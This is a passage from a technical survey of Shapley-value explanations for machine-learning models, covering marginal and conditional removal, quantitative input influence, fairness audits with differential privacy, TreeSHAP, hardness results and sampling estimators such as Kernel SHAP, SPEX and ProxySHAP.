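Off-distribution inputs can also mislead us about the narrower question of whether the model uses the column. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) imagine a company that wants to deploy a discriminatory model and knows that a regulator will examine it with one of these methods. The company wraps the model in a second program, which sends rows that look real to the discriminatory model and rows that look made up by an explanation method to a harmless one.

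An ordinary classifier can do this check. Slack and colleagues trained one to tell original rows from rows altered the way LIME or SHAP alters them. They tried the scheme on data about criminal defendants in Florida, crime in US communities, and German loan applicants. The hidden models decided by race alone in the first two and by gender alone in the third. In their summary, Slack and colleagues say that neither LIME nor SHAP flagged race or gender as an important feature for any test case.

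Unlike Frye's second network, these models use the forbidden column for every real person. Marginal removal therefore misdescribes the model itself, which matters even to people who side with Janzing. The attack requires deliberate deception and a good guess at how the auditor will alter the rows, but an honest developer is more likely to run into the same problem by accident. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that a model can match the true relationship everywhere in the data and still have very different Shapley values, because the model and the true relationship differ outside the data.

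Conditional removal would make the deception harder, since the wrapper would receive only realistic rows. But the auditor's rows must be realistic enough to pass the check, and the company knows its data at least as well as the auditor does.

Two proposals try to avoid strange inputs while keeping some of marginal removal's focus on the model. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* limits marginal removal to inputs that resemble the data. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) starts from a fixed baseline and multiplies the model's output by the probability of the input, so an impossible row has a value of zero. In the two-column example with baseline (0, 0), only the row (1, 1) then has a value above zero. That value is ½, so each column gets ¼, and the unused column gets credit again. The attributions also add up to a difference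 in weighted outputs, which is harder to explain to an applicant than a difference in scores.

### Choosing by purpose

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that both kinds of removal are legitimate and that the choice should depend on what the user wants to know. The paper uses linear models, where the difference is easy to calculate. For example, if f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ and each feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, marginal removal gives the features attributions of 1, 2 and 3 for the input (1, 1, 1). If x₂ and x₃ are normally distributed with correlation ρ, and x₁ is independent of both, conditional removal gives 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. As ρ approaches 1, the attributions for x₂ and x₃ both approach 2.5.

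Chen and colleagues recommend marginal removal for explaining a loan refusal to the applicant. They trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a lending website. For each applicant, they ranked the columns by attribution and set up to ten of them to their average values, in that order. The predicted risk fell much further when they used the marginal ranking. This result was nearly inevitable, because the log odds of default in a logistic regression are linear in the columns. A column's marginal attribution is therefore exactly how much the log odds change when that column moves to its average. The experiment also didn't test whether an applicant could change one column without changing others.

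For biological research they recommend spreading credit among correlated features. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a lasso, a type of regression that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal ones. This test is fairer because the right answer comes from the simulation, not from either definition. However, an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated genes, did about as well with marginal attributions. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

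Frye and colleagues' results support the same division. They used ten yes-or-no columns about other drugs to predict whether people had taken LSD, and trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 coalitions of columns. The average gain in accuracy from adding a column matched its conditional attribution in a single model trained on all ten. Conditional removal is therefore a good way to learn which columns carry information about an outcome, provided the model is accurate.

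Credit for an unused column can be useful. Chen and colleagues used a linear model without body mass index to predict deaths among 25,535 people in a US health survey. When they included the index among the features to explain, conditional removal gave it credit and reduced the credit of the other features. An auditor could also use conditional removal to see whether a model relies on substitutes for a column that the developers deliberately left out, although Chen and colleagues note that a simple check of correlations would also find those substitutes. Sundararajan and Najmi consider credit for an unused column an error because they want the attribution to describe the model.

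Neither marginal nor conditional removal shows what would happen if an applicant changed her circumstances. Reducing her debt might also reduce her missed payments. Marginal removal ignores that link, and conditional removal treats it the same as a link in the opposite direction. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead fills in the removed features with the values they would take if someone set the others. In the two-column example, if column 1 causes column 2, setting column 2 doesn't change column 1, and the attributions are (½, 0). If column 2 causes column 1, they are (¼, ¼). To compute these attributions, an analyst has to know or assume which features cause which.

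*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) also treats the choice among marginal, conditional and causal versions as dependent on the explanation's purpose, as Sarpong and Commey still did in 2026. They think it's usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, and they ask researchers to report the value function they used. That advice is sensible for researchers but less helpful to the refused applicant, who gets one list of reasons and can't see which version the bank chose.

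### What each choice needs

A fixed baseline needs a neutral value for each feature. Zero is an obvious choice for debt or missed payments, but no age is neutral. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing a baseline that suits the person who will read the explanation. If the bank gives the baseline row the applicant's own age, age gets an attribution of 0 and the list covers only things she could change. Neutral values are harder to find for text, images and sound.

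Marginal removal needs only a sample of data, which is a large part of its appeal, but the choice of sample affects the result. If the bank compared the applicant only with people whose loans it had approved, and they owed $8,000 on average, her debt would get about −0.21 instead of −0.18.

Conditional removal needs a model of how the features go together. For the five-column loan table, the analyst has to estimate how the missing columns are distributed for each of 30 coalitions, leaving out the full and empty ones. Aas and colleagues offer several ways to do this. The simplest assumes that all the columns follow a joint normal distribution, for which the formulas are known. A more flexible version, the Gaussian copula, keeps each column's own distribution and assumes normality only for the way they depend on one another. A third gives each training row a weight that shrinks with its distance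 from the applicant in the known columns:

weight = exp(−D² / 2σ²)

D is the distance, adjusted for the scales and correlations of the columns, and σ sets how quickly the weights fall as distance grows. If σ is very large, all rows count equally, which is the same as marginal removal. If it is very small, the estimate depends on only a few rows. This approach worked well when only about three columns were known, but the normal and copula versions did better when more were known, so Aas and colleagues also combined the approaches.

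For larger problems, Frye and colleagues use neural networks. They either train a generative model to fill in the missing features or train a model to estimate the value of each coalition directly. The second method is faster and more stable but less flexible. *Rational Shapley Values* warns that estimating joint distributions is hard in general, especially with many features or a mixture of types, such as incomes and job titles. Any mistake in the estimate changes the attributions, and a user who sees only the final numbers can't tell it from a real effect of the model.

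## Quantitative input influence: measuring inputs by random replacement

Like marginal removal, Datta and colleagues' QII uses values from other rows, but it starts from the complete input and replaces parts of it. The analyst first picks a *quantity of interest*, which can be any number that summarises the system's behaviour, such as one applicant's result or the gap between men's and women's approval rates. The analyst then measures how far this number moves when an input's value is replaced with one chosen independently of the rest of the row.

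### Replacing one input

To find the influence of input i, the analyst computes the quantity of interest on the real data, replaces the i-th value with a random draw from the same column, and computes the quantity again. The influence is the difference:

ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ)

Here Q is the quantity of interest, X is a row of real data, and X₋ᵢUᵢ is that row with its i-th value replaced by Uᵢ, a value from an independently chosen row.

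Datta and colleagues illustrate this with a moving company, an example that Merrick and Taly later borrowed. The company's program approves 20 per cent of women. Gender and lifting ability are strongly correlated, so past decisions alone don't show which of them the program uses. Replacing every woman's gender with a random value leaves the approval rate unchanged, but doing the same with lifting ability raises women's hiring by 20 per cent. The program therefore responds to lifting ability, although its decisions are also correlated with gender. This matters legally because an employer may be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

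For one person, the quantity of interest can be the probability that she keeps the decision she received. If she was refused, the influence of her debt is the chance that replacing it with a randomly chosen applicant's debt would reverse the refusal. Averaging each input's influence over all applicants gives a global ranking of the inputs.

### When no single replacement matters

Suppose a lender approves only applicants who are old and have a high income. Half of all applicants are old and half have a high income, independently of each other. The lender refuses a young applicant with a low income. Replacing only her age or only her income with a random value doesn't change the decision, because the other input still disqualifies her, so each input has an influence of zero on its own. If both are replaced with random values, the lender approves her with probability ½ × ½ = ¼.

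This is common in real data. Datta and colleagues checked a classifier on 19,537 people from the census data, and for more than half of them no single input had any influence. They therefore extend the definition to a set of inputs S:

ι(S) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ₛUₛ)

All the replacement values in Uₛ come from the same random row. Once the analyst has replaced the inputs in S, the *marginal influence* of input i is ι(S ∪ {i}) − ι(S). The Shapley value averages this over every order in which the analyst could replace the inputs.

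The young applicant's outcome is 0, so replacing both inputs has an influence of 0 − ¼ = −¼. Whichever input the analyst replaces first contributes 0, and the second contributes −¼. Each input therefore gets −⅛. The two attributions add up to −¼, the difference between her outcome and the average approval rate.

Datta and colleagues prefer the Shapley value but regard the choice of averaging rule as partly normative. For example, if nobody could change more than a few inputs at once, averaging only over small sets might be reasonable.

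### Why QII and marginal removal agree

For a single prediction, QII gives the same Shapley values as marginal removal. Let w(S) be the model's average output when only the features in S keep their values, which is how *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) writes SHAP's game under marginal removal. Let N be the set of all features. QII's game is then

v(S) = w(N) − w(N∖S)

This is the fall in output when the features in S lose their values. Game theorists call v the *dual* of w.

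In any given order, let P be the features ahead of feature i. Its contribution in QII is

v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) = w(N∖P) − w(N∖(P ∪ {i}))

The right-hand side is what feature i adds under marginal removal when the order is reversed, so that the features that came after i now come before it. An average over all orders includes every order and its reverse, so the two methods give the same result.

The young applicant is a small example of this. Under marginal removal, the average output is ¼ when neither of her values is known. Adding her age lowers it to 0, and adding her income then changes nothing. The input added first contributes −¼ and the second 0, the reverse of the QII calculation, and each input again averages −⅛.

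This result depends on taking all the replacement values from one row. *The Explanation Game* and *Explaining by Removing* (2020) both treat QII as drawing each column separately, as does the account of removal above. But the formula in the QII paper draws the whole set jointly. The difference affects models that use several columns together. Suppose the moving company hires only men who lift well, and the applicants are those in Merrick and Taly's invented data. For a man who lifts well, joint draws give 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting ability, while separate draws give 0.075 and 0.475. The results differ because separate draws imply that 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 per cent, of applicants are men who lift well, when the true figure is 50 per cent.

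QII's reports on individuals therefore share the strengths and weaknesses of marginal removal.

### Questions about groups

QII differs more from SHAP in the questions it can address. For *group disparity*, the quantity of interest is the absolute difference between the approval rates inside and outside a group. US employment practice often uses a ratio instead. Under the "80% rule", a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the rate for others. Datta and colleagues use the difference because the ratio is unstable when approval rates are low.

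Suppose the moving company hires everyone who lifts well and ignores gender. In Merrick and Taly's data, it would hire 56 per cent of men and no women. Replacing gender with random values changes nothing. Replacing lifting ability with random values would make the company hire half of each group, closing the gap in hiring rates. Gender therefore has an influence of 0 on the gap, and lifting ability has an influence of 0.56. Lifting ability is a *proxy*, an input associated with gender, and here it produces the whole gap. Datta and colleagues leave it to policymakers to decide whether using a particular proxy is discriminatory.

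Someone who already has attributions for individuals can get much of this from them. A group's approval rate is the average of its members' outcomes, so its Shapley attributions are the averages of its members' attributions. Subtracting one group's averages from the other's gives the attributions for the gap, provided that no replacement reverses which group does better. This shortcut relies on additivity, the axiom that Datta and colleagues found hard to justify. It doesn't work for the ratio in the 80% rule, which QII can still use as a quantity of interest.

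QII also allows other replacement rules. If someone asks why the bank refused her and approved her neighbour, the analyst can replace her values with the neighbour's, which serve as a fixed baseline chosen to suit the question.

In the census data, replacing marital status with random values reduced the gap between men's and women's rates by 0.09, compared with 0.07 for replacing sex. Replacing relationship within the household widened the gap by 0.09. The paper's charts show the change after replacement, so their signs are the opposite of those in the formula. In the youth survey, where the classifier predicted arrests, randomizing drug history widened the gap between racial groups by 0.08. Datta and colleagues conclude that using drug history made that classifier fairer, even though drug history is correlated with race.

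They also say that an income classifier without inputs such as marital status would be fairer, which doesn't follow from this test. Random replacement shows how the existing model behaves when a column becomes uninformative. A model retrained without that column could get much the same information from other columns.

### Withholding gender from the model

An experiment in the same paper shows how easily this can happen. Datta and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on each data set, once with gender as an input and once without. These are the results for logistic regression:

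| Data | Measure | With gender | Without gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | QII of gender | 0.036 | 0 |
| Census | Mutual information | 0.045 | 0.043 |
| Youth survey | QII of gender | 0.135 | 0 |
| Youth survey | Mutual information | 0.049 | 0.050 |

Mutual information measures how much a person's gender reveals about the classifier's output. It barely fell in the census data and rose slightly in the youth survey, so an auditor who relied on it couldn't tell whether gender was an input. QII is always zero for a column the model doesn't receive, because replacing that column can't change the output. But men and women can still fare differently when QII for gender is zero. On the census data, the paper's measure of disparate impact was 0.286 with gender as an input and 0.295 without it.

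Datta and colleagues also tested QII against a known amount of discrimination. They assigned people random ZIP codes and marked a fraction of them as discriminatory. Everyone in the protected group with one of those codes automatically got a negative result. As the fraction grew, the influence of gender in the census data rose almost in a straight line. The influence of marital status fell, because it could change the result for fewer people. This is good evidence that QII tracks direct use of a column, although the rule was unusually simple.

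### Reports for individuals

The census model, a decision forest, put Mr. X in the low-income group. In his report, his capital gains counted most against that result and his marital status counted most towards it, with his race and country of origin in between.

A more troubling case came from the youth survey. The classifier predicted an arrest for "Mr. Z", a Black man born in 1984, even though he reported no history of drug use or smoking, both strong indicators of arrest. His report showed race, birth year and gender as the main influences. Datta and colleagues conclude that the classifier was using race itself, rather than making decisions that merely correlated with it.

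Each measurement used 37,000 samples, enough to keep the error below 0.01 with at least 95 per cent probability. On an ordinary computer with 4 GB of memory, a Shapley report took 6.85 seconds for logistic regression, 7.78 for a decision tree and 9.30 for a decision forest. For a kernel support vector machine, a classifier that compares each new row with many stored examples, it took 2,522 seconds, or about 42 minutes. Reports for the faster models are quick enough for a developer to use while working.

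### Privacy and small groups

A report on one person draws on other people's records, so publishing it could reveal something about them. Datta and colleagues protect these people with *differential privacy*, which adds random noise so that changing any one record has little effect on the probability of each possible published result. The amount of noise depends on how much changing one record could change the true figure. For an input's influence on one person's outcome, that change is at most 1/|D|, where |D| is the number of records, so a large data set needs very little noise.

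For group disparity, the limit is 2 divided by the size of the group or of the rest of the data, whichever is smaller. Datta and colleagues treated a result as useless if the noise exceeded 0.005. In the census data, the noise almost never exceeded that level for the 3,124 Black people, but it did so 8 per cent of the time for the 311 people recorded as American Indian or Eskimo and 13 per cent of the time for the 271 listed as "Other". Even these rates look low, because the usual type of noise, scaled to 2/311 for the group of 311, would exceed 0.005 about 46 per cent of the time. Audits of discrimination may therefore be least reliable for the smallest minorities.

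### Rows that don't exist

QII grew out of work on measuring influence from data alone. A year earlier, in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, Datta, Datta and colleagues counted how often two rows that differed in only one feature had different outcomes. They showed that this count, up to a constant factor, is the only measure that meets a set of axioms for yes-or-no classifiers. They left additivity out of the axioms because, in this setting, combining it with their symmetry and dummy conditions would have forced every influence to be zero.

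Researchers tested the measure on Google's advertising system, using 1,200 simulated users with different settings for gender, age and language. The users received 32,451 ads. Language had the most influence overall (0.141), followed closely by gender (0.124) and age (0.120). The largest influence on any single ad was 0.167, for a Spanish-language ad that Google showed only to users who had chosen Spanish, as one would expect. The experiment worked because the researchers could create users with every combination of settings. Ordinary data may contain no two rows that differ in just one feature, in which case the measure is zero for every feature.

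QII solves this problem by creating the missing rows and running the model on them, but some of those rows are impossible. *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick, 2017) gives the example of medical records, where such a method might need a prediction for a pregnant man. Similarly, Mr. X's record lists his education twice, as "11th" and as the number 7, so replacing only one of these entries can produce a contradictory row.

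Sliwinski and colleagues returned to using only the data. Their measure compares a person's row with every other row. It adds the difference between the two rows if they have the same label and subtracts it if they don't, with a weight that depends on how far apart the rows are. The measure never requires an impossible row. But it can't distinguish a program that uses gender from one that uses lifting ability if both make the same decision about every person in the data.

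### From columns to deep networks

Datta and colleagues said they had not considered inputs without "well understood semantics", and named image recognition, speech recognition and video surveillance as areas for future work. Researchers who later took up that work kept the quantity of interest but measured influence differently.

*Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) uses gradients, which measure how fast an output changes when a value in the network changes slightly. It averages them over a *distribution of interest*, such as a single image, all images of cats or the whole data set. The method can measure the influence of units inside the network as well as pixels. Gradients don't require a replacement for a missing pixel, but computing them requires access to the network's internals, which QII doesn't need.

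Shayak Sen, who co-developed QII, pursued the same approach in his doctoral thesis, *Influence-directed Explanations for Machine Learning* (2018). The thesis splits an explanation into two questions: which factors influenced the outcome, and what those factors mean. The meaning of a table column is largely clear from a heading such as "Marital status", but a unit inside an image network has no heading, so someone has to work out what it responds to.

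*Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) applies the approach to BERT, a language model that predicts hidden words. The quantity of interest can be chosen to explain, for example, why the model scores "is" above "are" in a particular gap. The method computes influence by averaging gradients along a straight line of inputs, without drawing replacements from other sentences.

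### QII as software

QII also became a commercial product. Anupam Datta, who led the original work, co-founded TruEra in 2019, and the company offered customers a choice between SHAP and QII. TruEra's *Choosing an Influence Algorithm* described QII as a set of proprietary methods for estimating Shapley values efficiently. The 2016 paper had used the name for a family of measures, including measures for groups, so a "QII value" in TruEra's software and one in the paper may refer to different things. A free Python package on PyPI, *qii_tool*, implements the paper's method without its privacy protections.

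TruEra later expanded into testing applications built on large language models, beginning with an open-source library called TruLens. Snowflake, a cloud data company, bought TruEra in 2024. In the following weeks, it promised to keep TruLens open source and added features such as faster checks on whether an application's answers are grounded in its source material. These checks assess the answers and do not divide an output among its inputs. Anupam Datta now leads Snowflake's AI research, according to his profile on the company's website, and works mainly on evaluating, optimising and securing AI agents that write code and work with data.

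## The cost of computing Shapley values

A model with m features has 2ᵐ coalitions, and the Shapley formula uses the value of every one. The five-column loan table has 32 coalitions, which a computer can evaluate in a moment. Mr. X's table, with 13 columns, has 8,192, and a table with 30 columns has more than a billion. For some kinds of model, an algorithm can find the exact Shapley values without evaluating each coalition separately. For the rest, analysts usually estimate them from a sample of coalitions.

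### Exact answers for linear models and trees

For a linear model, the simple calculation used for the refused applicant's debt is exact under marginal removal:

φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the feature's coefficient, xᵢ its value and μᵢ its average in the background data. Lundberg and Lee give the model's intercept as the base value for this formula, but the base value and attributions generally add up to the prediction only if the base value is the model's average output.

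Conditional removal is slower even for a linear model. If the columns follow a joint normal distribution, the analyst can estimate two sets of matrices by sampling coalitions, then use them to explain any number of rows almost instantly. The six hours of preparation in the leukaemia experiment were spent on this kind of calculation.

Lundberg and Lee also found a shortcut for functions that take a maximum, like the prize in the quiz game. It sorts the inputs by size and needs about m² steps instead of m × 2ᵐ.

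TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for decision trees. Suppose a tree gives a score of 0.80 to everyone who owes $20,000 or less. Among people who owe more, it gives 0.60 to those with no missed payments and 0.30 to the rest. An applicant has high debt and two missed payments, and the baseline is someone with low debt and no missed payments. Any combination of their values leads to exactly one of the tree's three end points, or *leaves*. TreeSHAP therefore treats each leaf as a separate small game and adds up the results.

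Suppose a mixture reaches a leaf only if r particular features have the applicant's values and s others have the baseline's. If the leaf's score is c, each of the r features gets c × (r − 1)! s! / (r + s)!, and each of the s features gets −c × r! (s − 1)! / (r + s)!. The fractions are the shares of orders in which adding that feature brings the mixture to the leaf or takes it away. In the example:

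| Leaf | Score | Whose debt | Whose missed payments | Credit to debt | Credit to missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 0.80 | Baseline's | Either | −0.80 | 0 |
| High debt, none missed | 0.60 | Applicant's | Baseline's | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| High debt, some missed | 0.30 | Applicant's | Applicant's | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Total | | | | −0.35 | −0.15 |

The totals add up to −0.50, which is the applicant's 0.30 minus the baseline's 0.80. The method is fast because each leaf involves only the features on the path to it. In a tree six questions deep, that is at most six features, even if the table has hundreds. Because Shapley values are additive, the method also works for forests of trees.

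Chen and colleagues distinguish two variants in their survey of these algorithms. *Interventional TreeSHAP* repeats the calculation for each row of background data and averages the results, which gives exact attributions for marginal removal. Its running time is proportional to the size of the trees and the number of background rows. *Path-dependent TreeSHAP* needs no background rows. Where a tree splits on a removed feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. For a tree with L leaves and depth H, the running time grows with L × H². A forest of 100 trees, each with 64 leaves and a depth of six, takes roughly 230,000 steps.

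The path-dependent variant is meant to approximate conditional removal, but its attributions depend on the order of the questions in the tree. Suppose 30 per cent of past applicants have high debt, 20 per cent have missed payments and 12 per cent have both. For the same applicant, the variant gives −0.29 to debt and −0.12 to missed payments. If a second tree asks about missed payments before debt but gives every applicant the same score, the attributions become −0.18 for debt and −0.22 for missed payments, so missed payments now look more important. Interventional TreeSHAP gives −0.26 and −0.15 for both trees. A bank that wants its stated reasons to depend only on its scores should therefore use the interventional variant.

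### Proofs of hardness

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that some models have no comparable shortcut unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. They showed that when the features are independent, computing the Shapley values is just as hard as computing the model's average output.

One half of the proof is short. The attributions add up to the gap between the prediction and the average, so subtracting their sum from the prediction gives the average. For the other half, Van den Broeck and colleagues use the fact that the Shapley formula weights all coalitions of the same size equally, so the analyst needs only the total value for each size, not each coalition's value. To find these totals, the analyst computes the average output several times, each time making the explained row's own values more likely by a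 different amount, and then solves a set of linear equations.

The average is easy to compute for linear regression, decision trees and forests. It is #P-hard for logistic regression and for neural networks with sigmoid units, so it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known fast algorithm. The logistic regression result applies when the output is a probability. If the bank explains the log odds instead, the model is linear and the simple formula works.

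When features are dependent, computing exact Shapley values is hard even if the model just outputs one of its input columns. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved this for conditional removal, using the rows of a table as the data distribution. They conclude that no fix can make path-dependent TreeSHAP compute exact conditional values in a reasonable time. The proofs cover only exact answers in the worst case, so they don't rule out good estimates.

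### Random orders

*Permutation sampling* estimates the Shapley value from its definition. The analyst picks a random order of the m features, runs the model with every feature removed, then puts the features back one at a time, running the model after each step. A feature's contribution in that order is the change in output when it is put back. One order takes m + 1 model calls. The analyst repeats this for K orders and averages each feature's contributions. The contributions in any order add up to the total change in output between having no features and having all of them, so the averages do too.

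Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method draws separate orders for each feature, which takes about twice as many calls to the model for the same number of contributions. But it lets the analyst stop early on features whose contributions hardly vary and use more calls on the others.

If the model's output lies between 0 and 1, each contribution lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, then limits the error in a feature's attribution:

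probability that the error is at least ε ≤ 2 exp(−Kε²/2)

With 100 orders, the error is below 0.27 with at least 95 per cent probability. Getting it below 0.05 with the same confidence takes about 2,950 orders. These are worst-case figures. If a feature's contributions have a standard deviation of 0.1, 100 orders give a typical error of about 0.01.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of features, but the cost of each order does. The table shows the cost of 100 orders with a single replacement value for each removed feature, assuming that the model can handle 100 calls a second:

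| Input | Features | Coalitions | Model calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census record | 13 | 8,192 | 1,400 | 14 seconds |
| Image divided into patches | 196 | about 10⁵⁹ | 19,700 | 3 minutes |
| One second of sound | 16,000 | about 10⁴⁸¹⁶ | 1.6 million | 4.4 hours |
| Image of 224 × 224 pixels | 50,176 | about 10¹⁵¹⁰⁴ | 5 million | 14 hours |

If the analyst averages over 100 background rows for every coalition, these figures grow a hundredfold, to 140,000 calls for the census record and 500 million, or 58 days, for the pixels. Drawing one new background row for each order takes fewer calls. The estimate is still right on average, but it is noisier.

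For the census record, sampling is hardly necessary. With a fixed baseline, evaluating the model on all 8,192 coalitions takes under a minute and a half and gives the exact Shapley values. The image in patches takes only 14 times as much computation as the census record. That makes computation a good reason to explain images by patches instead of single pixels, but a weak reason not to explain them at all. For pixels, the problem is worse than the table shows. If 50,176 attributions share a total of 1, they average 0.00002 each, and an error of 0.05 would be far larger than that.

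### Kernel SHAP

In permutation sampling, each model call helps to measure at most two features, the one just added and the next one. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP uses each call to help estimate all of them. It runs the model on a sample of coalitions and fits the additive formula, φ₀ plus the attributions of the features present, to the results by weighted least squares. The weight of a coalition S is

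π(S) = (m − 1) / [C(m, |S|) × |S| × (m − |S|)]

where C(m, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that if the regression includes every coalition, the fitted attributions are exactly the Shapley values. While preparing their paper, they discovered that economists had already published an equivalent result.

The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, so the formula must match their outputs exactly. In the sickness game, it must give 0 for a patient with neither symptom and 2 for a patient with both, so the two attributions must add up to 2. Fever alone and cough alone each have a value of 5 and the same weight. The formula comes closest to both values when it gives each symptom an attribution of 1, which is its Shapley value.

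With 13 columns, a coalition of one column has 462 times the weight of a coalition of six. There are far more coalitions of six, but their total weight is only 0.29, compared with 1 for the single-column coalitions. The fit depends most on coalitions that contain very few or nearly all of the columns.

Lundberg and Lee compared Kernel SHAP with LIME and Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used only three of 100. They estimated one feature's attribution for one prediction from each tree, repeating the estimate 200 times for each number of model calls. Kernel SHAP gave more accurate estimates with fewer calls than sampling, while LIME's attributions could differ considerably from the Shapley values. But the comparison covered only one feature in each of two small models, and the version of Kernel SHAP they used included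 a penalty that favours attributions of zero, which suits a tree that ignores 97 of its features.

Chen and colleagues ran a broader test on forests with 10, 79 and 280 features, using TreeSHAP to get the true values. A version of Kernel SHAP did best on the first two. With 280 features, methods that make more model calls for features whose contributions vary more did better, probably because many of the features had almost no effect. To check this explanation, they added 100 useless columns to the smallest data set. The extra columns slowed the estimates down, but affected the methods that focus on variable features least.

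The version that won on the smaller tables used *paired sampling*. Whenever it evaluates a coalition, it also evaluates the complement, which consists of all the features the coalition leaves out. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain why this helps. They split the value function into an odd part and an even part:

odd part = [v(S) − v(complement of S)] / 2

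even part = [v(S) + v(complement of S)] / 2

Only the odd part affects the Shapley values, because whatever a feature adds to the even part in one order, it takes away in the reverse order. Paired sampling lets the regression separate the two parts, so the even part no longer disturbs the estimate.

Fumagalli and colleagues also compared estimators on eight tasks with 14 to 101 features, allowing about 100 calls per feature, as in the cost table. The mean squared error of permutation sampling was 3 to 16 times that of LeverageSHAP, an improved form of Kernel SHAP. Since the squared error of permutation sampling is inversely proportional to the number of calls, it would need roughly 3 to 16 times as many calls to match LeverageSHAP's accuracy.

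*PolySHAP* (2026) adds terms for interactions to Kernel SHAP's regression, which makes the fit more accurate but much slower. With 101 features, the pairs alone add 5,050 terms. Fumagalli and colleagues' method, OddSHAP, uses decision trees to find the important terms in the odd part, then runs the regression only on those. It had the best average rank in their comparison, and on the task with 101 features its squared error was about a sixth of LeverageSHAP's.

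### Training a network to predict the attributions

All these methods repeat their computation for each new prediction. FastSHAP instead trains a second neural network, the *explainer*, that takes an input and returns all its attributions at once. The training uses Kernel SHAP's regression, as Chen and colleagues describe. For many inputs and coalitions, it compares the coalition's value with the value implied by the explainer's attributions, and adjusts the explainer to reduce the weighted squared error. This doesn't require computing any true Shapley values first. A perfect explainer would output the exact Shapley values.

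In practice, the explainer is imperfect, and retraining it gives somewhat different attributions. These may not add up to the prediction, so FastSHAP spreads any difference equally over the features. The method assumes that new inputs resemble the training inputs, and it saves computation only when there are many predictions to explain. For example, if training took 10 million model calls, FastSHAP would have to explain about 500 images of 196 patches each before it used fewer calls than permutation sampling. Neural networks have another shortcut, Deep SHAP, which passes contributions back through the network.

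### Assuming that few interactions matter

Analysts can also save calls by assuming that most features don't interact. Chen and colleagues describe two methods, L-Shapley and C-Shapley, that consider only coalitions of a feature's neighbours, such as nearby pixels. These methods give biased estimates when distant parts of the input interact.

A more flexible approach allows interactions between any features but assumes that only a few of them are large. It relies on the fact that any value function is a sum of 2ᵐ terms, one for each set of features. Each term keeps the same size but changes sign whenever someone adds or removes a feature in its set. For the sickness game, the terms are:

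| Term | Neither symptom | Fever only | Cough only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fever | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Cough | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Fever and cough | −2 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Score | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Adding the fever always raises the fever term by 1. It raises the joint term by 4 if the fever comes first and lowers it by 4 if the fever comes second, so its average effect on the joint term is zero. The fever's Shapley value is therefore 1. Knowing the large terms is enough to estimate the Shapley values and the interactions well, without running the model again.

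*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) finds these terms with a technique from error-correcting codes, which are used to recover messages sent over noisy lines. It chooses the coalitions so that the 2ᵐ terms fall into a small number of groups, and the model's outputs reveal only each group's total. If few terms are large, many groups contain just one large term. SPEX then alters the coalitions in known ways and runs the model again. Each alteration either flips the large term's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on which features are in that term's set, so the pattern of signs identifies the set. SPEX uses the terms it has found to refine its measurements and repeats the search until the results stop changing.

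SPEX works for inputs with about 1,000 features, whereas methods that list every possible interaction had handled only about 20. But Kang and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail if many terms are large. It also needs about 20,000 model calls for 100 features and interactions of up to five of them, according to Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) in *ProxySPEX*. Permutation sampling with 100 orders would take 10,100 calls but would not estimate interactions.

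ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many calls as SPEX because it also assumes that large interactions have large parts. If three words have a strong joint effect, pairs of them probably do too. In 20 examples from each of two tasks, Butler and colleagues found that removing one feature from a large term gave another large term over 80 per cent of the time on average. Decision trees suit such patterns because they build up combinations one feature at a time. ProxySPEX runs the model on random coalitions, trains a set of small trees to predict the outputs, and extracts the terms from the trees. Butler and colleagues used it on inputs of 60 to 512 features. For 512 features, their formula gives between 9,200 and 36,900 calls, whereas 100 random orders need 51,300.

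Trees trained in this way can predict the model's outputs incorrectly, which makes the attributions wrong too. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, a method that corrects for these errors. It also trains trees to imitate the model's outputs for different coalitions. It computes the trees' attributions exactly, using a leaf-by-leaf calculation like TreeSHAP's, so a shortcut for trees can help explain any model. It then estimates attributions for the trees' errors and adds them to the result, which additivity permits.

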